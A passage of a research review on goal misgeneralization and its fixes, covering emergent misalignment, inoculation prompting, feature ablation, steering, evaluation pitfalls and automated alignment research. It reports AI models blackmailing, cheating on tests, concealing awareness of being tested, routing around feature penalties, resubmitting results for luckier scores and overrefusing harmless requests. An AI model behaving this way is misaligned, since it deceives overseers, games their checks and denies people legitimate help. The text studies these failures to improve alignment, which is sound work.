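Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They also acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, that they do not fully understand why the methods work, and that the results may not carry over to larger models or other companies' training.

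### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

Training on a narrow task can also cause bad behavior in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in a task's tests, can have the same effect.

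Inoculation prompting limits the spread of bad behaviour learned in training. Developers add an instruction during training that requests or permits the behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction relieves the pressure on the model to change in general, because the model already behaves more like the training examples when the instruction is present.

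Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, sketch a mathematical model of this. In simplified form, let b be how often the training examples show the bad behaviour, and a how often the untrained model shows it when given the instruction. Training only has to close the gap between them. If a share k of what the model learns carries over to prompts without the instruction, the unwanted change there is about

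k(b − a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every training example shows cheating (b = 1) and that k = 0.8. A model that cheats 5% of the time at the start of training changes by 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If an instruction makes it cheat 90% of the time from the start, it changes by only 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. The method therefore needs an instruction that the model obeys, and there isn't always one. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to produce the bad behaviour, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. A low k would not help, because the useful skills in the training data would not carry over either.

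In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) compared inoculation prompting with documents. They used reinforcement learning to teach Llama-3.3-70B to cheat on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour in other settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a countermeasure, the runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

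For the other approach, they first trained the model on 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find security flaws. The model accepted this view by every measure of belief. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, which was worse than without the documents. One test was responsible for the part of the increase that was present before the model learned to cheat, but the difference remained statistically significant when that test was excluded.

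Jose and Stastny's explanation is that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. They tested this with documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Models that then learned to cheat did give more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The explanation also fits the cheese experiment, which created a new association, and Tice and colleagues' failure to prevent emergent misalignment with documents about good AI.

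Anthropic's results fit it less well. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude blackmailed people because fictional AIs do, then training on their stories weakened an association Claude had learned in pretraining. The important difference may be that later training did not reward bad behaviour, while Jose and Stastny's model was learning to cheat.

Inoculation prompting also has a weakness that standard tests can miss. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined it and two other remedies, mixing harmless data into the training set and training on harmless data afterwards. All three made the models look well behaved on the usual questions, but the bad behaviour came back when a prompt resembled the training data. For example, after training on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o misbehaved in less than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions.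 When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25% for one with 90%.

After inoculation prompting, the instruction could trigger the misbehaviour, and so could harmless instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its own models, where both conditions probably hold, so this result is encouraging for Anthropic.

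### Data or algorithm?

None of these methods changes the loss function. Document training uses the ordinary next-word prediction objective, and fine-tuning on advice uses the same objective on better answers. In that sense they are data fixes, so their successes don't contradict the low forecast for fixes that change only the loss.

Advice data and reasoned responses demonstrate the intended behaviour. Documents about a constitution can also state the intended goal in words, which no CoinRun level could do. This can change the model's inductive bias before training reaches the ambiguous examples. Better pretrained weights had a similar effect on image classifiers.

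Inoculation prompting is the closest of these methods to an algorithmic fix. It changes only the context, so that the model can fit the training data without becoming worse in general. The tasks, bad behaviour and reward can stay the same, and it adds no examples of better behaviour. But someone still has to notice the bad behaviour in advance and describe it, just as someone has to divide the training data into domains for IRM or groups for GroupDRO.

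### A changed goal or only changed behaviour

Goal misgeneralization is defined by behaviour, so a changed goal should show up as different choices across many new situations, including ones far from the training data. By this standard, training on near copies of Anthropic's test changed the model's behaviour but did little to change its goal. The advice data provide stronger evidence of a changed goal, because training on them improved the model's actions in a setting the data never mentioned and raised its scores on a broader audit. However, a model that recognizes tests could produce the same scores without a changed goal.

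A model's statements about its values are poor evidence of whether training has changed them. After the 164 contrary assignments, Baines and colleagues' model mostly chose the cheapest crew, but its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. They also trained a related model using reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself.

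Khursheed and colleagues ran a more revealing check on whether their constitution had made the model care about avoiding harm. The constitution had slowed the model's slide into answering harmful requests, but when they trained another model on a constitution without the rule against harm, that slowed the slide about as much.

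## Can acting on a network's internal features do better?

The methods discussed so far change a model's data, prompts or objective, and training then determines which concepts the network relies on. Other methods directly change how the network uses particular concepts. If the network represents both the intended concept and the proxy, a person might recognize the proxy and remove it, even when no training example separates the two.

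Suppose that a classifier for cows and camels computes

score = a · shape + b · background

and answers "cow" when the score is positive. Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In training the two always agree, so the data cannot distinguish a = 1, b = 3 from a = 4, b = 0. With the first pair of weights, a cow on a beach scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the classifier calls it a camel. Someone who can see which term stands for the background can set b to zero. The score becomes +1 and the answer is right, without a single new picture.

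Real networks don't come with labelled terms. To find some, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features, each meant to be understandable to people.

### Deleting features from a trained classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a method on this idea and named it SHIFT. They worked with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. At any point in the network, the activity is a list of numbers x, which a sparse autoencoder rewrites as

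x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature. On any given text, most features have a strength of zero. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture.

SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's answers on its training data would change if each feature were zero, and list the features that matter most.
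2. Have a person read the texts that activate each listed feature most strongly, look at the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data.

The classifier had to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The researchers found 67 features behind the classifier's answers and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

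| Method | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
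| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A classifier that ignores gender would match it 50% of the time. SHIFT clearly outperformed the concept bottleneck, a rival method in which the classifier receives only scores for how closely a text resembles each concept on a list. With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. The retraining used the same biographies that had led the original classifier to rely on gender, but with the gender features removed, the same data and objective produced a classifier that followed nearly the right rule.

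SHIFT succeeded in the hardest case, a perfect spurious correlation, where retraining the last layer would need a balanced dataset. But this was one task with one tiny model, and gender is an easy concept to recognize. The people who judged the features had also designed the test, so they knew what to look for. SHIFT also used information that the training set lacked, because the texts that helped people interpret the features came from The Pile, a broad collection of writing in which gender and profession are not perfectly linked.

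Marks and colleagues suggest a more serious application, to language models rewarded for answers that people approve of. Approval and good behaviour may predict that reward equally well. Removing the "approval" features would then be like removing the gender features, but they did not test this.

### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes earlier than SHIFT. It removes chosen concepts from a language model's activity while fine-tuning is under way, so that the model has to fit the data without them. If d is a direction of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept and h is the activity, the edit is

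h ← h − (h · d) d

which deletes the part of h that lies along d.

The effect depends on which concepts the researchers block. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tested this with a related method on a medical language model. Blocking features that reflect artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking an equal number of features related to mortality made them worse. If having fewer features were generally helpful, both changes should have improved the predictions.

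In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) use a penalty instead of deletion and describe how to find the features. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, which also caused emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to learn the bad financial advice without the broader misalignment. This is a strange goal, but it makes the test demanding because the method has to prevent bad behaviour everywhere else while the training data reward it in one area.

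They first let a copy of the model become misaligned and compared it with the original on 44 prompts to find which autoencoder features had changed most. Next they adjusted these features one at a time. They kept a feature if moving it one way made the original model misbehave and moving it the other way made the misaligned copy behave better. Finally, they ranked the remaining features by how much each could change behaviour before the answers became incoherent, and chose 20.

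They then fine-tuned the original model again with a new objective:

ordinary loss + λ · Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

Here zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model being trained, and zₖ⁰ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature. For features that weaken as the model becomes misaligned, the two terms are swapped.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to separate test prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers above the penalized one prevented most of this incoherence. The same 20 features also worked for six other kinds of harmful training data, such as insecure code and wrong health advice. At one setting, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage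 points and performance on the trained task fell by 4%. Penalizing random features, or those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all.

Unlike SHIFT, this procedure starts from observed failures. Someone has to produce a misaligned model and recognize its misbehaviour on the 44 prompts, which are in effect distinguishing situations. However, the training set doesn't need examples of good answers to those prompts.

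The main weakness was that misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this, so changes in those layers cannot be the whole explanation. Replacing the activity at the penalized layer with the original model's activity removed the misalignment, and a new search of that layer found more features that could control misalignment. Blocking the old and new features together kept misalignment lower. Most likely, the model had learned to produce the same behaviour through features that the penalty did not cover.

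Rosenfeld and colleagues had to construct by hand a network that gets around IRM's penalty, but here ordinary training seems to have produced a network that gets around a penalty. Methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge have a related problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

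### Adding a bad trait during training

Preventative steering needs no sparse autoencoder. It uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 in a paper of that name. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. To find the "evil" direction, researchers have the model answer the same questions under a prompt that asks for evil behaviour and under one that asks for helpfulness. They then subtract the average activity:

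e = mean activity under the evil prompt − mean activity under the helpful prompt

During fine-tuning, they add this vector to the activity h at one layer:

h ← h + α e

To prevent evil behaviour, researchers add a vector for an evil direction during training and remove it when training ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model doesn't need to move in that direction itself to fit the data. Inoculation prompting relies on the same idea but uses an instruction instead of a vector.

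*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent comparison. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. The table shows results averaged over the four datasets. The aim was again to let the model learn its narrow task, so a good method has a low first number and a second number near the unprotected model's 35.7%.

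| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers in the trained area (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 |
| Mixing in selected safety data | 1.0 | 36.3 |
| KL penalty on the model's outputs | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 |
| Penalty on any change in internal activity | 18.8 | 36.0 |

Preventative steering nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, while a penalty on all internal changes did nothing, so targeting the right direction clearly helped. But adding 5% of well-chosen ordinary data did almost as well without interfering with the trained task. For this data, Kaczér and colleagues chose harmless conversations that misaligned models predict much less accurately than an aligned model does.

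The difference was larger in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. When the evil vector was added during training, accuracy stayed at 66% with a low strength and fell to 38% with a higher one. Mixing in safety data, here chosen at random, left accuracy at 91% or slightly higher. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so a vector that distorts those answers may leave it with little to learn from.

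Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their penalty gives a better trade-off than preventative steering, inoculation prompting or a KL penalty. They did not compare it with mixed-in safety data, which did best overall in the other study, so we don't yet know whether blocking features improves on choosing data well.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a harder task in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using training data that showed the unwanted trait directly. Fine-tuning alone raised sycophancy and hallucination scores to between 89% and 100% in three models. The strongest steering they tested still left sycophancy between 28% and 76%, and hallucination between 70% and 95%. Each figure comes from a single run, but steering seems much better at limiting the spread of a trait than at cancelling one that the training data show directly. Dubiński and colleagues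 reported that steering was not a common part of production training as of April 2026.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

SHIFT and BLOCK-EM are only as good as the features they start from. Sparse autoencoders, much like robustness algorithms, showed promising early results that faded once researchers compared them with strong baselines.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on probing, which means training a small classifier to read some property from a model's internal activity. They compared probes that used autoencoder features with probes that used the raw activity, including logistic regression, a standard and very simple classifier. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. They hoped readable features would help a probe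 find the relevant concept, especially when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

The comparison imitated a researcher who uses validation data to pick the most promising probe for each task. With plenty of training data, the researcher would pick an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, which would slightly lower average performance. Adding autoencoder probes did not help when data was scarce or unbalanced either, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

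Eight of the tasks had out-of-distribution test sets. In some, the text was in a different language, or cartoon characters replaced historical figures. Logistic regression on the raw activity generally did better on these tests too. Since logistic regression is ERM applied to a network's activity, this nearly repeats the DomainBed result.

Kantamneni and colleagues also ran a small experiment that resembles SHIFT. For three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model rank eight features by relevance, using written descriptions, and then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. The chance that a probe scored a random positive example above a random negative one rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and they concluded that the third task needed all eight features. Pruning features by their descriptions can help, but the gains were far smaller than in the biographies experiment. In *takeaways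 from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly misled by promising results that vanished when they found a better baseline.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a task closer to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to a Gemma model. The out-of-distribution test used new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests. It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. Linear probes on the model's raw activity were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it and did well on familiar test data, but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training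 the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues did find one good use for sparse autoencoders. The features revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the team then removed. Removing them also helped the linear probes, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But the team thought it could probably have found the differences without autoencoders, given more time.

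These results weaken the case for SHIFT but don't refute it, because a probe needs features that capture the whole intended concept, while SHIFT needs features that capture the unintended one and leaves the rest of the network in place. Kantamneni and colleagues count SHIFT among the few positive results, but they note that each of these studies examined a single example in detail and that the baselines varied in rigour.

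Autoencoders may also be the wrong tool for a sound idea. Marks and colleagues could interpret essentially none of the individual neurons in Pythia-70M, so they needed an autoencoder. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in newer and much larger models are understandable. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than the simple baseline of classifiers trained on labelled examples.

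### From full explanations to readable translations

Both of the largest interpretability teams have since lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific problems and measuring the results (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team followed a year later. It had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but this has proved difficult, and it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

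One reason for the change is that models increasingly complete tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Another is that Claude and other AI models have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators of such incidents need to know what led to the model's decision. Lindsey thinks translating internal activity into text is more tractable than fully explaining the network. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

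*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first turns internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to reconstruct the activity as accurately as possible. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

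That information helps developers judge whether good test results reflect a good goal. A translator could help them find situations where the intended goal and its proxy lead to different behavior, but they would still need one of the other methods to change what the model does there.

### When the premise fails

The cow example assumed that the network represents the intended concept. If it doesn't, a is zero, and deleting the background leaves the classifier with no useful information. This may be true of the CoinRun agent, since Trinh and colleagues suspect that its features don't represent the coin. Language models are more promising because they represent many human values, but a model can have a concept and still not apply it to a particular prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted cases where adding a direction to a model's activity failed to produce the intended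 answer. In the most common type, which made up between 30% and 90% of failures, the activity already pointed away from the direction before it was added. The paper takes this to mean that the model did not encode the concept for that prompt.

The autoencoder can also miss the unintended concept. In Pythia-70M, the autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the network's activity. A proxy in that remainder would never appear on the list of features a person reviews. Smith and colleagues found that even linear probes did worse when applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the part it discards can matter. They could not tell whether the model lacks a single concept of harmful intent or has one that the autoencoder missed.

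A feature's label may be wrong or incomplete. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, steering with the "hallucination" vector reduced hallucination in one Qwen model only to 77%, but it cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72% to 4%. This side effect was welcome and may have come from undoing damage that the fine-tuning data had done to the model's refusals, but the vector's name does not suggest that it would change refusals more than hallucination. Steering with the sycophancy vector in a Llama model slightly raised the success rate on the same benchmark, from 8% to 12%, although tests of general ability and coherence showed nothing unusual.

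Poor labels also reduce accuracy in image classification. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) steers image networks away from spurious correlations using 1,852 visual concepts that passed a quality check. When the researchers relaxed the check, the list grew to 2,435 concepts but became noisier, and accuracy on ImageNet-R, a test set of artistic renditions, fell from 48.5% to 44.9%.

A subtler problem is that feature labels can be ambiguous in the same way as the training data, because people usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. This worked for gender and profession because ordinary writing mentions enough male nurses and female professors to tell the two apart. But a network might have one feature that stands for "this is true" and another that stands for "the overseer will believe this". If every text that people can check activates both, they have no basis for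 deciding which one to delete.

Finally, the tool has to work on inputs unlike those that researchers used to build it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a direction that represents a concept in familiar text may fit new topics or tasks poorly. The autoencoder probes for harmful requests also lost accuracy on new jailbreaks. Researchers could measure that loss because they knew which requests were harmful. If a system does work that nobody can check, trusting the tool would again mean relying on unexplained generalization, which a good alignment plan should avoid.

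Researchers can train natural language autoencoders on any input, because the training target is the network's own activity and no verified answers are needed. But the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so it could in principle produce wording that helps the second copy reconstruct the activity and misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability tools and changes to the prompt.

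## How should a proposed fix be tested?

Several promising results in this field shrank or disappeared under better comparisons, including those for robustness algorithms in DomainBed and for sparse autoencoders on probing tasks. A fix for a learned goal should be held to the same standards, whether it changes the loss, the data or the network's features. Most of DomainBed's rules carry over with small changes. But language models raise a further problem because, unlike image classifiers, they can recognize a test and behave differently in it.

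### A fair chance for ordinary training

A proposed fix should be compared with ordinary training that gets the same data, the same computing time and as many attempts at finding good settings. It is easy to give the two methods unequal data when the fix comes with its own, such as the extra levels in which ACE's agents practised. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set a good example on computing time by giving ordinary training a longer run.

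The test should also account for human effort. People judged 67 features for SHIFT, so a fair comparison would be a classifier retrained on as many balanced biographies as they could have labelled in the same time. Low-effort alternatives like this can be strong, as mixing ordinary data into training was when compared with preventative steering.

### Choosing the final model without peeking

Training with different settings produces many versions of a model, and someone has to pick one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to make this choice. The rule for choosing must not use results from the test shift, because that raises scores even when the method does nothing.

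Suppose a researcher trains 20 versions of a model, and every one of them would get 60% right on an endless test. On a real test of limited size, their scores scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of, say, two points. The highest of 20 such scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value:

60 + 1.87 × 2 ≈ 63.7

If the researcher reports that version and compares it with a baseline trained once, the method appears to gain 3.7 points. With 150 versions, this false gain would be about 5.3 points.

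Fresh test examples from the same source would expose this kind of luck. They would not expose the other effect of peeking, which is to select settings that really do suit one test shift but may not suit the next. The coloured digits show how large the total effect can be. These are accuracies from the first version of the DomainBed study:

| Pictures used to choose the settings | ERM (%) | IRM (%) | IRM's lead (points) |
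|---|---|---|---|
| Spare pictures from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | −0.2 |
| Pictures from the hidden domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | +11.7 |

A researcher who used test data to select the IRM model but not the ERM model would report an 18.2-point lead for IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore ask researchers who select models this way to disclose it and to limit how many times they check test accuracy. DomainBed allows 20 checks and doesn't let researchers stop training early when test accuracy happens to be high.

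The usual way to select a model without using test data is to score it on held-out training levels. This has a serious flaw for learned goals, because an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right both get full marks on those levels. Designers who want to choose between such agents need at least two kinds of situations where the agents behave differently. They can select the model on one kind and keep the other for a single final test. If they have only one kind, they should fix the settings in advance. How the model is selected can matter more than the method itself, as it did for one of DivDis's rivals on CelebA.

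*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues) measured how much peeking adds on larger image collections. On one half of NICO++, a collection with six kinds of background, peeking added 1.26 points when each test domain had its own settings, but only 0.72 points when three test domains shared one choice. On the other half, sharing reduced the gain from 0.49 to 0.10 points. Using one model for several test shifts is therefore an easy but incomplete safeguard.

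Pretraining can also leak test information. On one DomainBed collection, Yu and colleagues found that a pretrained network scored 67.9% when they trained only its last layer and 65.5% when they trained the whole network. Much of the score apparently came from labelled photographs seen in pretraining rather than from the training domains. They then reran ten algorithms using weights pretrained without labels and, on the larger collections, two test domains at a time. One algorithm fell from third place to eighth and another rose from seventh to second, while SWAD stayed first. A language model's pretraining text may include whole published tests, so researchers need some test scenarios written after the model's training cutoff.

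### More than one kind of shift

Good performance under a single distribution shift is weak evidence that a model learned the intended goal, because a proxy may give the right answers there too. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 shifts for reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They trained each model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another. Some shifts are simply large, such as from Python programming to American history. Others test for a specific wrong rule, such as one where the instruction forbids something but mentions a $100 reward for doing it anyway.

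The largest model tested, LLaMA-30B, did well on the large shifts. After training on Python problems, it judged history answers with 84% accuracy. It did much worse on the probing shifts, and often chose the disobedient response when the text offered money for it. Over all the shifts, its choices were right 66% of the time and matched a crude rule 70% of the time, that of picking the response that was more predictable to the original language model. Larger models did better on the large shifts but not, on average, on the probing ones. Testing only the large shifts would have suggested that the models had learned to judge instruction-following.

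Clymer and colleagues then compared seven ways of controlling what a model learns. No method could use data from the test task, except one example at a time when judging it. Let S be a method's accuracy on the new task, Z the accuracy of the crude rule, and T a rough ceiling, the best accuracy they reached by training on the new task itself. The score is

(S − Z) / T

The table gives average scores for four of the methods. The baseline, LoRA, is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The other three look for a direction in the network's internal activity. Mass mean shift uses the difference between average activity on good and bad responses. Linear artificial tomography prompts the model to consider a concept, and contrast-consistent search uses pairs of opposite answers.

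| Method | 15 hardest shifts (%) | Large shifts (%) | Probing shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 12 | 7 | 14 |
| Linear artificial tomography (better version) | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 4 | −20 | 16 |
| LoRA | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The first column shows the official benchmark, where mass mean shift scores three times as high as LoRA. But Clymer and colleagues chose those 15 shifts partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, which puts LoRA at a disadvantage. In the wider sets, mass mean shift ties with LoRA on the large shifts and leads by only five points on the probing ones. Contrast-consistent search is the best method on the probing shifts and by far the worst on the large ones, so its rank depends on which kind a researcher tests.

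Average scores also obscure how far these methods were from solving the problem. The ceiling on the 15 hardest shifts was about 48%, and on six of them even mass mean shift performed close to chance or worse. Clymer and colleagues note that a reward model's worst cases matter more than its average, because a model trained on its scores may exploit its weak spots.

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because its models are far weaker than current ones and none of them write answers. But its finding about simple directions has held up reasonably well. Linear probes on raw activity were also the best detectors of harmful requests in Google DeepMind's later tests. More recently, researchers have used AI agents for part of the search for better methods. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a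 weaker model's supervision, and did better than human researchers.

### Ten failures and 1,601 proposed methods

The most extensive test of this kind is reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct ten measurable faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and receive the model's scores. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks.

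For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method cannot make up for one failure with a large gain elsewhere. The best methods achieved from 26% of the possible improvement for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

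The gains held up fairly well on unseen tests. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods and saved Petri for the final test. Petri is an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and has the conversation graded. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every audit, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, some of the unseen benchmarks were very similar to the seen ones. For example, the one for power seeking used different games from the same collection.

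Using several benchmarks was essential. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents optimize for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads. The winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Agents that optimized for a single jailbreak benchmark produced similarly narrow results, and many of their highest-scoring methods made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

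In the audit, the methods that won on the benchmarks did better than the untrained model but about the same as methods from the middle of the ranking. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1 in the same order. The winners' lead over the mid-ranked methods on the benchmarks may have come partly from luck or a closer fit to the benchmarks, as in the peeking example, but four audited methods per fault are too few to tell.

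By DomainBed's standards, the untrained model is also too weak a baseline. The closest thing to a tuned ordinary baseline is a side experiment on sycophancy, in which agents restricted to ordinary supervised fine-tuning tried at least 150 methods. They achieved at most 4.5% of the possible improvement with data they built freely, and at most 6.0% with public data. The figure rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model to match a copy of itself, such as one answering without pressure from the user, and to 26.4% with no restrictions.

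This is a rare case where the objective mattered more than the data. It fits the exception for penalties that keep a model close to a version that already behaves well. The copy also adds information, because its answers show what the model says when nobody pressures it. Chen and colleagues ran each variant only once and did not check these results on unseen tests.

The comparison with people needs similar care. Twenty-eight researchers with published work on these faults submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, over several runs, the agents' best methods averaged 85% of the possible improvement, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the people could not see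 a score and try again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' result upwards and do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help them.

A test also has to be able to detect side effects and rare failures. The agents' methods had to pass a check on general ability, but it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and every chosen method passed. Rare failures are harder still. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples, and if a model misbehaves once in 1,000 cases, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 200 independent examples is

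0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

A monitor found 39 attempts by AI agents to cheat among 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. None of these methods became a reported result. As AI agents do more of this research, limits on how often a test can be used will have to apply to them too.

### Models that recognize a test

A language model may notice that a scenario looks staged and behave well for that reason. The effect on results is easy to calculate. Let m be how often a model misbehaves when it takes a situation to be real, and r the share of test scenarios it recognizes. If it always behaves well in those, the test shows a rate of

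(1 − r) · m

Suppose m is 10%. A model that recognizes 20% of the scenarios (r = 20%) then misbehaves in 8% of all the scenarios. If further training raises r to 90% and leaves m unchanged, the misbehavior rate falls to 1%. The training appears to have removed most of the problem, but the model is no safer in use.

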